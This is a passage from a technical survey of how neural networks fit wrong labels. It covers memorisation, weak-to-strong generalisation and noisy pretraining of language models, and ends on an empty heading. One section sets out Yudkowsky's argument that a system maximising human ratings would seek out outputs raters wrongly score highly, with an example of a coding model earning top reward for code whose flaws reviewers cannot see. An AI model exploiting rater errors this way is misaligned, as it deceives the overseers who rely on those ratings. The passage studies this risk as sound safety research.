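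Pretraining might separate the two cases more effectively, because it can make the third premise false. A model that has seen many kiwis in pretraining may classify one correctly without any kiwis in its fine-tuning data. The correctly labelled kiwi would then have a memorisation score near zero, and a wrong label on a kiwi would conflict with what the model has already learned, as the robin's does. Larger pretrained models could then need fewer labels because they have learned more, without being more prone to memorise. This would fit Wu and Wei's results with probes, but it is still a prediction. Even a model that can classify kiwis correctly may fit the wrong label if fine-tuning goes on long enough.

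One of Feldman and Zhang's experiments does not test this idea, although it may appear to. They kept the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. But the features came from a network that had already trained on every label, including those left out of the subsets. That training had moved the memorised images close to others of their given class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

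The result shows that most memorisation happens before the final classifier layer, even though that layer has over 200,000 weights for 50,000 images. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) mentions earlier claims that networks learn hard examples in their last few layers. The result and these claims could both be true, since the last few layers include more than the classifier.

### Which labels a network fits first

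Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) shows the same order in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network at first predicted the correct class for many of the mislabelled images, but later switched to their wrong labels.

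When the data consist of two clusters in a high-dimensional space, even a linear classifier can provably learn the true pattern first and fit the wrong labels later. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted probability and the given label. An untrained classifier gives both classes a probability of about 0.5, so all examples pull equally hard and the correctly labelled majority determines what it learns first. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and the classifier has learned to give the correct class a probability of 0.9. Correctly labelled examples then pull with a strength of 0.1 and mislabelled ones with a strength of 0.9. Together, the mislabelled examples now pull harder (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) than the correctly labelled ones (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). A high-dimensional space has enough directions unrelated to the true pattern for the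 classifier to fit every wrong label.

This order explains why early stopping helps, since it ends training while the correct labels still dominate. Liu and colleagues designed ELR, the method Xue and colleagues later tested, to preserve that balance for longer. It adds the average over all examples of

λ ln(1 − p·t)

to the loss, where p is the network's current vector of class probabilities for an example and t is a running average of its earlier ones. This term weakens the pull of wrong labels and keeps up the pull of correct ones after the network has learned them. At 40% symmetric noise, ELR raised ResNet-34's accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 48.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

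Many other methods treat examples with a high loss early in training as probably mislabelled. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods tend to keep the easier examples, which may not be varied enough for the network to generalise well. As with the kiwi, a network may be slow to fit a rare example whether or not its label is right.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the opposite order. In its arithmetic experiments, networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates. Training was full-batch, so every update used the whole training set. The paper suggests that each update lowers the loss on both groups of labels, but the improvement per example can be larger in the smaller, mislabelled group. With small batches, each batch contains different wrong labels, so the updates favour any particular one less consistently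 and the effect may disappear.

The paper also gives results for a three-layer network on MNIST, where each epoch was a single update.

| | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5% noise, epoch 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% |
| 5% noise, epoch 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% |
| 20% noise, epoch 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% |
| 20% noise, epoch 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% |

These figures are poor evidence that the network memorised wrong labels first. Suppose it had learned nothing about the individual wrong labels and gave the correct class equally often for both groups of images. After the first epoch, it would give an incorrect digit about 97% of the time, and one in nine of those digits would match a randomly chosen wrong label, for an overall match rate of 10.8%. The same calculation predicts 6.0% and 5.8% after the second epoch. The observed values are all close to these predictions, so memorisation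 is not needed to explain the early lead of the wrong labels.

The arithmetic results need a different explanation. In those tasks, the networks fit their training data long before they learn the rule. Until then, correct answers are probably as arbitrary to the network as wrong ones, so there is no simple pattern to learn first. Early stopping would also be a bad idea here, because it would end training before the network learned the rule.

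### Arithmetic with wrong answers

The main task in the same study is addition modulo 113. The network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Half of the 12,769 possible questions form the training set. The researchers replaced some of the training answers with others chosen at random, at noise rates including 30% and 80%. They trained two-layer networks of nine widths, from 17 to 4,097 hidden units, for 200,000 epochs. The smallest has about 5,900 parameters and the largest about 1.4 million, or over 200 per training example.

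Test error followed a double-descent curve. Once the networks were large enough to fit all the wrong answers, widening them further never lowered test accuracy and often raised it. The pattern held for three optimisers, for training sets of 40% to 60% of the questions, and for subtraction and multiplication. Test loss also generally fell with width in this range, so there was no sign of a final ascent. Accuracy kept improving with width in ReLU networks but levelled off with two other types of unit.

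A network that uses the same weights for both inputs didn't benefit in this way. It must give the same answer to 100 + 50 and 50 + 100, but random errors usually give the two questions different labels. The network therefore can't fit all the errors however wide it is, and its accuracy varied irregularly with width. When both questions had the same wrong answer, the network could fit the errors, and accuracy again rose with size.

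The networks had learned more of the correct rule than their test accuracy showed. With correct labels, each hidden unit learns weights that rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. If the waves for the two inputs and the output have the same frequency and the right phases, the units together favour the correct remainder. The researchers found the strongest frequency in each unit's output weights and kept only that frequency in all of the unit's weights. This gave nearly perfect test accuracy even at 80% noise, although the unfiltered networks did badly. The removed parts mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

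At 80% noise, 20% of the labels are still correct and each wrong answer accounts for only 0.7%, so the training data contain plenty of information about the rule. The filter recovers the rule without any labels known to be correct, but the researchers had to know that the solution would be periodic, and no such clue is available for most real tasks. They also applied a version of the filter to a transformer, which raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

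The study also looked for separate groups of hidden units responsible for the rule and the errors. In sufficiently wide networks, the group that gave the best accuracy on held-out questions shared no units with a second group that could reproduce the wrong answers on its own. This gives some support to the idea that extra capacity helps keep errors separate from the rule. However, keeping only the first group improved test accuracy much less than filtering the whole network did, so the rule must be spread across many units, including some that also store errors.

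### Correct answers inside networks that give wrong ones

*Reason to Rote* traces how language models compute the wrong answers they have memorised. A four-layer transformer learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had false sums. By step 4,000, it gave the correct sum for almost all of the mislabelled examples, and it began to memorise their false sums after step 5,000.

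The researchers then applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers, to see which first digit it would give if it stopped there. For sums with a memorised false answer, the correct digit came out about 50% of the time at layer 2, and the false one about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model still partly computes the correct answer and then replaces it.

A second task shows that recalling a memorised false answer can depend on the correct computation. The model learned facts such as "Adam is mentored by Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", then answered questions such as "Who does Adam's mentor have a crush on?" Some of the training answers were false. The question alone identifies the false answer, so the model could in principle recall it without using Drew. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the model's internal state,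 it became considerably worse at recalling the false answers.

This helps explain why a few wrong labels can do so little damage. The model makes small adjustments on top of a general method and leaves it in place for new questions. The researchers tested noise rates of only 2% to 10%, and they expect the general method to fail eventually as noise increases.

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found that image networks also retain useful information under much heavier noise. They trained networks without explicit regularisation on partly shuffled labels, then built a simple classifier from the outputs of each layer. The classifier fits a flat subspace for each class to the outputs for all training images with that label, including the mislabelled ones. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace is closest in angle to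 the layer's output for that image.

With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, a fully connected network classified 34% of test images correctly, while this simple classifier reached over 80% using one of the network's later layers. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the figures were 25% and about 75%. With the best layer, the classifier was more accurate than the network's own output in every setting where some of the labels were wrong, except for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise rate. Standard methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours did about as well as this classifier.

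Much of the harm in these networks therefore comes from how the later stages turn features into an answer, as *Escaping Parameter Space* found near the interpolation threshold. But avoiding the damage can work at least as well as recovering the information afterwards. The MNIST network would have scored over 90% if training had stopped at its best epoch.

### Larger models memorise faster

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), by Tirumala and colleagues, found that larger language models memorise their training data faster. In the arithmetic study, wider networks also memorised both correct and wrong answers faster. Chai and Xiong did not measure memorisation, but their results on repeated text are consistent with this.

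If larger models learn more from each example, we would expect them to memorise faster. Faster memorisation doesn't show that they learn wrong labels more readily than correct ones, because most of what a language model memorises is ordinary text, and the arithmetic networks also fitted correct answers faster. To show that size increases the harm, an experiment would have to find that it speeds up the fitting of wrong labels more than the learning of the underlying pattern.

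Larger networks fit wrong labels sooner, so a developer who switches to a larger network without changing the length of training may train past the best stopping point. In the arithmetic study, though, the widest networks fitted the wrong answers soonest, and their final test accuracy was still at least as high as that of any other network large enough to fit them all.

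## Systematic label errors and stronger learners

The wrong answers in the arithmetic study were random, but systematic errors follow a pattern that a network can learn like any other. More examples make the pattern easier to learn, and a better learner may reproduce it more faithfully on new inputs, without memorising anything. Systematic errors can also do more harm than random ones at the same noise rate, as confusable-pair noise did in the encoder experiments.

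### When the most common label is wrong

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 photographs of wolves, of which annotators have labelled 6,000 "husky" and 4,000 "wolf", and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups. A classifier that calls every animal a husky agrees with 60% of these labels, while one that correctly calls them all wolves agrees with only 40%. Training a classifier to agree with the labels therefore favours the wrong answer. Under cross-entropy, the outputs that minimise the loss are the label frequencies, 0.6 for "husky" and 0.4 for "wolf", so the top answer is still "husky".

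More data makes this outcome more certain. A learner that takes a majority vote among wolf labels gets the wrong answer 60% of the time with one label, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If the wrong labels were instead spread evenly over nine other classes, each class would get under 7% of the labels, "wolf" would lead with 40%, and more data would make the right answer more certain. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that networks whose predictions converge to the true label probabilities approach the best possible classifier under symmetric noise below the (K − 1)/K threshold. The same convergence leads to the wrong answer for the wolves because most of them share one wrong label.

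The best predictor of the labels gives each input x the label j with the largest P(ỹ = j | x). It is wrong wherever a wrong label is the most common one for that kind of input, even if the overall noise rate η is low. For example, if wolves make up 1% of the dataset, 60% of them have the same wrong label, and all the other labels are correct, the predictor mislabels wolves even though η is only 0.6%.

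A stronger learner can tell more kinds of input apart, which may expose it to errors that a weaker one averages away. The following example is slightly adapted from a comment on *and all the shoggoths merely players*, an online dialogue about AI alignment. Every card in deck A originally shows 0, every card in deck B shows 1, and someone swaps a third of the cards between the decks. If the swaps are random, the best prediction is 0 for every card in deck A and 1 for every card in deck B, which is right for the original decks. Now suppose the swaps affect every third card, so that the noise rate is the same and the correct label is still in the majority in each deck. A learner that can count positions will predict every swap, and so will be wrong about a third of the original cards. One that can't count will still answer 0 for deck A and 1 for deck B, and will be right about all of them.

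Rolnick and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, so that a digit had its correct label about 14% of the time. Under uniform noise, each wrong label had a share of about 9.5%. They then raised the share of one wrong label until it equalled that of the correct one. In separate runs, the favoured label was a digit the network often confused with the correct one, a digit it rarely confused with it, or a random choice, and the results differed little.

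Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. It then fell to about 50%, judging by the paper's graph. This is expected if the network has learned the label frequencies, because at a tie both labels are equally common. The experiment did not go past the tie, but by the argument about the wolves, accuracy would fall towards zero once the wrong label became more common.

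### Label errors in standard test sets

Real label errors may contain patterns that larger networks learn better. The best-known evidence on this comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they searched the test sets of ten standard image, text and audio datasets for label errors, using the full dataset where there was no separate test set.

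For each dataset, they compared the given labels with the predictions of a classifier that had not trained on those labels. A method called confident learning used the disagreements to estimate how often each class carried each wrong label. It then flagged the estimated number of errors, starting with the examples for which the classifier scored another class furthest above the given one. Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. The workers saw typical examples of the given class and the predicted class, and chose one label, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors by this test.

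| Dataset | Labels found to be wrong | Errors with an agreed correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 18 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.90% | 173 |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | 1,428 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | 318 |

The average label error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%, and the highest was about 10%, for a collection of quick sketches. These are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total error rate closer to 20% for ImageNet. But more than half of the problem images showed both the labelled object and another one.

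Northcutt and colleagues then tested 34 pretrained models on the ImageNet images whose labels had an agreed correction. NASNet, a large network, matched the original wrong labels most often but ranked 29th on the corrected labels. Xception, another large network, fell from second to 24th, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

Northcutt and colleagues say that this is not traditional overfitting, because the models had not trained on these held-out images. The larger models had generalised better to the given labels, including the wrong ones. This is the fourth kind of sensitivity described at the start of this reference, the reproduction of systematic errors on new inputs. They leave the cause open. Larger models may learn more of the patterned errors in the training labels. Researchers may also have chosen the designs of newer, larger models partly for their scores on these same flawed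 test labels. Or larger models may perform worse when corrections change the distribution of labels.

The way the images were chosen may also have affected the ranking. For ImageNet, a ResNet-50 flagged the candidates and suggested the corrections. A ResNet-50 therefore already preferred the corrected labels on these images, which probably helps explain why ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second. It may also have helped similar networks such as ResNet-18. The paper reports the same trend among 13 models on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 did better than the larger VGG-19 on corrected labels. But CIFAR-10 had only 18 corrected images, so each one changes a model's score by 5.6 percentage points.

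Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of models on ImageNet as a whole, since only 2.9% of the images with a clear label needed correcting. To see when the ranking would change, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share reached 9%. At that point, the other images still outnumbered the mislabelled ones by ten to one, so ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest.

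This calculation kept the models fixed, so it shows how the choice of model depends on the mix of test images, but not what would happen if the same networks were trained on noisier labels. The paper recommends correcting at least the test labels before choosing a model, and considering smaller models when a dataset is much noisier than the standard ones.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

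A more direct way to study size is to give students of different sizes the same flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using language models related to GPT-4. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then used its predictions on other examples to fine-tune a larger one. The small model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its errors are systematic because they reflect what a small model can't do.

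They compared the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, the accuracy of the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

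| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

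A stronger student can be more accurate even if it closes a smaller share of the gap to its ceiling. In a separate ImageNet experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.6%, and the students were simple classifiers built on two pretrained networks. The student built on the weaker network reached 60.7%, which was 58% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to the student's ceiling. The student built on the stronger network reached 64.2%, but this was only 42% of the way because its ceiling was much higher.

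The language-model students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Agreement fell as student size increased, most of all on the questions the supervisor had got wrong, so larger students copied fewer errors even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite among image models.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, it also often overfitted within the first epoch, with its accuracy rising and then falling. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning general patterns in the supervisor's labels rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

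Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the two models were close in size, and sometimes made the student worse.

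Fine-tuning on the flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal features. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the student's features scored 72% on average across several tasks before this fine-tuning and 78% after it. A model fine-tuned directly on correct labels scored 82%. As in Ketha and Ramaswamy's image networks, the features held more correct information than the network's answers.

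### Errors that are easy to copy

The larger students may have resisted their supervisors' errors only because those errors were hard to predict. An appendix to the same paper tests this with supervisors of equal accuracy whose errors have different structures.

In one experiment, researchers extracted features from a language model as it read science questions. They built supervisors that could use only some of the features and a student that could use all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. Trained on a supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. They then randomly flipped correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy, and the student trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random flips to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's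 accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but copied the systematic ones.

In another experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by adding it to every question in a line such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. With the confidence term, they recovered about 5%, compared with 80% on the original questions. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may predict human errors easily because they learn from so much human text. If so, the paper's main results make human supervision look easier than it will be.

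Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of copying for students that are linear in their weights. Let f be the true function and e the supervisor's error, so that the student trains on f + e. Suppose it has unlimited data and learns the closest function it can represent. Write Pf and Pe for the parts of f and e that the student can represent. Then

supervisor's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²

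student's squared error = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

A student model trained on a supervisor's labels learns the supervisor's errors that it can represent, but not the rest. It also fails to learn any part of the true function that it can't represent. The student is more accurate than the supervisor if the error it avoids is greater than the error this failure adds.

In the second formula, giving the student more functions to choose from can only reduce the first term, the part of the truth it misses, and increase the second, the part of the supervisor's error it copies. In an invented example, the supervisor has a squared error of 5. A small student can represent 1 unit of that error and misses 2 units of the truth, so its error is 3. A larger student that can represent everything misses none of the truth but copies every mistake, so its error is 5. A student that could represent the whole truth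 but only the same 1 unit of the supervisor's error would have an error of 1. Extra capacity therefore helps to the extent that it lets the student fit more of the truth than of the supervisor's mistakes.

This formula leaves out pretraining and short training runs, which probably explain why the larger students in OpenAI's experiments copied fewer errors. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a set of experiments with open models, describes the student's training in terms of evidence and priors. The training labels are evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb over the truth, but pretraining gives the student a prior that favours the truth. On this account, better pretraining makes a student less likely to copy the errors, while training on more labels from the same supervisor makes it more likely to.

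Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that extra labels can make a student copy its teacher's errors even without pretraining. In their first model, teacher and student are the same kind of linear regression with p weights and no regularisation, and the student trains on the teacher's answers to m new inputs. Once m reaches p, the answers determine every weight and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer inputs, the smallest-norm fit keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and it may discard more of the teacher's error than of the true signal. The student can therefore beat the teacher only when m is below p. Depending on the noise and the data, it may do so for all such values of m, for one range of them or for two separate ranges.

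The paper also analyses students with more random features than the teacher. In some settings, such a student beats the teacher only if the number of labels stays within limits. In others, the student must exceed a certain width, after which additional labels help. Whichever is scarcer, labels or width, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. The paper cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which training on more of a teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage, despite a large difference in capacity.

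Other theoretical work describes several ways a student can avoid its teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds that a student can make up for a teacher's weak regularisation, or use features from its own pretraining that the teacher lacks. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) measures the overlap between the errors a weak teacher tends to make and what the strong student can represent, and reports that this overlap correlates strongly with the student's performance. In all these accounts, the teacher's accuracy alone can't predict how much its errors will harm the student.

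A recent attempt to remove the supervisor's errors had very good results in small models, but the results did not carry over to a larger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude then worked on the problem for five days. Their best method recovered 97% and also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the improvement may come from selecting the luckiest of many attempts.

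Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, treats the supervisor's mistakes as instance-dependent label noise. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example from the supervisor's confidence and the student's answer before fine-tuning. It then recalculates the labels and trains the student on the new ones. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

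### Will stronger models learn the errors in human ratings?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict the errors too. A system powerful enough to maximise those ratings would seek out cases that people wrongly rate highly, and he expects that to be fatal.

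A comment on *and all the shoggoths merely players* illustrates the worry with a programming model. Reviewers reward code in which they find no security flaws. Once the model is better at security than its reviewers, code can earn the highest reward and still be full of flaws they can't find. Reviewers usually misrate such code, so collecting more ratings doesn't help.

One of the dialogue's two characters makes the opposite argument, pointing out that networks still classify digits well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asking why biased ratings wouldn't also cause only a small loss of performance. Commenters disagreed about what Rolnick and colleagues' biased-label experiment and the weak-to-strong results imply.

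One commenter took the digit experiment as evidence against Yudkowsky. Labelling many 1s as 7s is a simple, predictable error even if most 1s keep their correct label. If networks tended to learn such errors, accuracy should have fallen as the error became more common, but it barely fell.

Another replied that the experiment supports Yudkowsky's account, but only slightly. If 20% of 1s are labelled 7, a network that has learned the error perfectly will give 7 a probability of 0.2 when shown a 1. The test counts only the network's top answer, which will still be 1. On this reading, accuracy should stay high until the two labels are equally common, fall to about 50% at that point, and approach zero beyond it. The ratings to worry about are those that people get wrong more than half the time.

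The second reading explains the digit results better because it predicts both the flat part of the curve and the drop to 50%. Another commenter objected that accuracy in the ImageNet experiment fell steadily as uniform noise increased, even though the correct label always kept its lead. But the effective sample size predicts such a decline when data is limited. The digit experiment provides little evidence of how often human ratings are wrong in the harmful way, because the researchers chose the label frequencies.

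The two sides also disagreed about the language-model students. For the first commenter, the important result was that larger students kept improving under the same supervisor, so they were not increasingly learning its errors. The second estimated from the paper's graphs how much harm the copied errors did on the language tasks:

| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student agrees | Student wrong, share of all questions |
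|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By this estimate, the student is wrong on 34% of questions, and on 28% of questions it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. The commenter concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

A third commenter pointed out that this attributes too much to copying. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student would have got many of them wrong even after training on correct labels. The paper's results allow a rough check. A strong model fine-tuned on correct labels scored 82% on average across a subset of the tasks, an error of 18%. If the student's error with correct labels were also 18%, the supervisor's labels would account for about 16 of its 34 points of error, still nearly half. But the two error figures come from different sets of tasks, so we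 can conclude only that the true number is probably well below 28.

The same commenter thought the appendix gave the best reason to doubt that the main results will hold for stronger models, since students often copied errors they could easily predict. A larger model starts out better at predicting the right answer, but it may also be better at predicting its raters' errors, so greater size could help or hurt. Another commenter expected that careful early stopping would usually keep larger students from doing worse, though their performance might level off. This would depend on how quickly models of each size learn the errors compared with the task.

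Neither experiment tests the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which a system searches for outputs that will receive high ratings. A model of human preferences can be accurate on average but badly wrong on a few unusual replies, and a system that optimises its outputs against the model may find those replies. Burns and colleagues trained models to predict preferences but left training a chatbot against those models as a test for future work.

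## Noisy training data in large language models

Language models learn from more than human ratings, and what counts as a wrong label depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the label is the next token, so a garbled web page supplies thousands of wrong labels. Each garbled token is also part of the input for predicting later tokens. In fine-tuning, the label is the target answer, such as "positive" for a favourable review. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. The model doesn't learn by imitating the reference answer, so a wrong reference answer does harm only by changing which solutions earn the reward.

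Larger models, especially deeper ones, have been less stable when pretrained on noisy text. Very few experiments on later training stages vary only model size.

### Pretraining runs that diverge

Sometimes the loss in a pretraining run rises sharply and does not recover, which is called divergence. Developers have often suspected garbled text as a cause. Zhang, Garg and colleagues tested this by adding random tokens to clean text in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026). They trained models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps, which excludes brief spikes. No run on clean text diverged.

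Training runs on noisy text diverged more often as the share of random tokens rose, and larger models diverged more often than smaller ones at any given noise rate. The researchers then varied depth and width separately.

| What changed | Layers | Width | Parameters | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width only | 10 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 540 million to 3.4 billion | Limited |
| Depth only | 5 to 35 | 2,048 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion | Large increase |
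| Both | 5 to 20 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 472 million to 5.2 billion | Increase |

The 35-layer model diverged in three of its 20 runs (15%) when only 5% of the tokens were random. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The general trend with depth is more reliable because it is based on several depths and noise rates.

Total parameter count is a poor guide to the risk of divergence. Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, diverged about as often as ordinary models that use the same number of parameters per token. One mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters in total and used 1.3 billion per token.

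Part of the effect of depth may come from the learning rate. The researchers used the same peak learning rate for every model, with a scaling method designed mainly to keep the rate suitable as models get wider. The method corrects less for extra layers, so the rate may have been too high for the deepest models, though not high enough to cause trouble on clean text.

The size comparisons used the most harmful noise the researchers could find, tokens from a set of only five inserted at random between the clean ones. Real gibberish often has a small vocabulary too. A hash code, for example, contains only digits and a few letters. In a 540-million-parameter model with 55% noise, drawing the random tokens from a larger vocabulary made divergence less likely. Overwriting clean tokens did less damage than inserting new ones between them, and the choice of the five tokens hardly mattered.

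The failure seems to involve attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to use. Each attention layer compares a query vector q for the current token with a key vector k for each earlier one, and gives the pair the score

q·k / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. If one score is far above the others, almost all the attention goes to a single token and training can become unstable. The researchers recorded the largest score after 1,000 steps. With noisy data, some runs diverged in settings where it exceeded about 1,800. When they instead caused divergence on clean data with an excessive learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000. Both thresholds were similar across model sizes, so a developer can use them to tell which problem a failing run has.

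A simple remedy for the noise problem is QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them. In the 540-million-parameter model, it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. The link between depth and divergence may therefore be much weaker in models that already use it.

Divergence is different from overfitting, because a diverging run gets worse even on its own training text. Each of these runs also ended before the model had gone through its data once, so there was no repetition to encourage memorisation. Among the 540-million-parameter runs that stayed stable, more noise raised the loss on clean tokens, but Zhang, Garg and colleagues report this for only one model size. Their experiments show that noise makes larger models harder to train, but not that larger models generalise worse from noisy data when training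 succeeds.

The runs were also short. Each model trained for 20,000 steps of about 260,000 tokens, or some 5.2 billion tokens in total. That is one token per parameter for the largest model, compared with twenty under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. A stable run could therefore have diverged if training had continued.

### Why random text can do little harm

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a much milder effect. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of web text, with random tokens added at rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. No run collapsed, and the loss kept falling as training went on.

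These results are consistent with the divergence experiments, in which a 540-million-parameter model didn't diverge in any of 20 runs with 30% noise, even of the most harmful kind. Ru and colleagues used a smaller model, less noise and a vocabulary of about 50,000 random tokens, so neither study's results would lead us to expect divergence. Zhang, Garg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the type of noise.

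The loss may rise only slightly because ordinary text almost never begins like gibberish, so a model can tell from the preceding tokens which of the two it is reading. It can then predict likely words after ordinary text and spread its probability evenly after gibberish. Sacrificing accuracy on clean text to study the gibberish more closely would gain little, because no general rule can get the loss on evenly distributed random tokens below ln 50,256, or 10.8 nats. Ru and colleagues prove a version of this argument on the assumption that clean and noisy passages never share the same opening. That assumption suits separate blocks of gibberish but is much less suitable for random tokens scattered through real documents, which may be another reason why the two studies differ.

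A model could still lower its loss by memorising the random tokens one by one. However, the loss on the noise fell very slowly, even though training went through the dataset about 25 times. Limited capacity would explain this. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this model a capacity of about 450 million bits. At 5% noise, the dataset contains about 400 million random tokens, and recording them at nearly 16 bits each would take over 6 billion bits. Even if it stored nothing else, the model could hold only about 7% of the noise. A model with about 1.7 billion parameters could in principle hold all of it, so the mild result may not carry over to much larger models that repeat the same text as often.

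The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal features. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% with clean pretraining and between 71.1% and 71.3% at all three rates of evenly spread noise. Noise concentrated on a narrow band of the vocabulary lowered the average to 69.8%, although it had raised the pretraining loss less. Ru and colleagues take this as a sign that noise can do damage that doesn't show up in the loss. But with small neural networks instead of linear probes, accuracy was 71.0% with clean pretraining and 71.1% with the concentrated noise, so the evidence for hidden damage is weak.

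*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tests models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. Training first on synthetic sequences lowered the larger model's final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats at every noise rate tested. Extra training on ordinary web text gave only marginal gains, so the benefit does not come simply from more data. The researchers tested the smaller model over a wider range of noise rates, and the results do not show whether noise harms the larger or the smaller model more.

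### Fine-tuning on flipped labels

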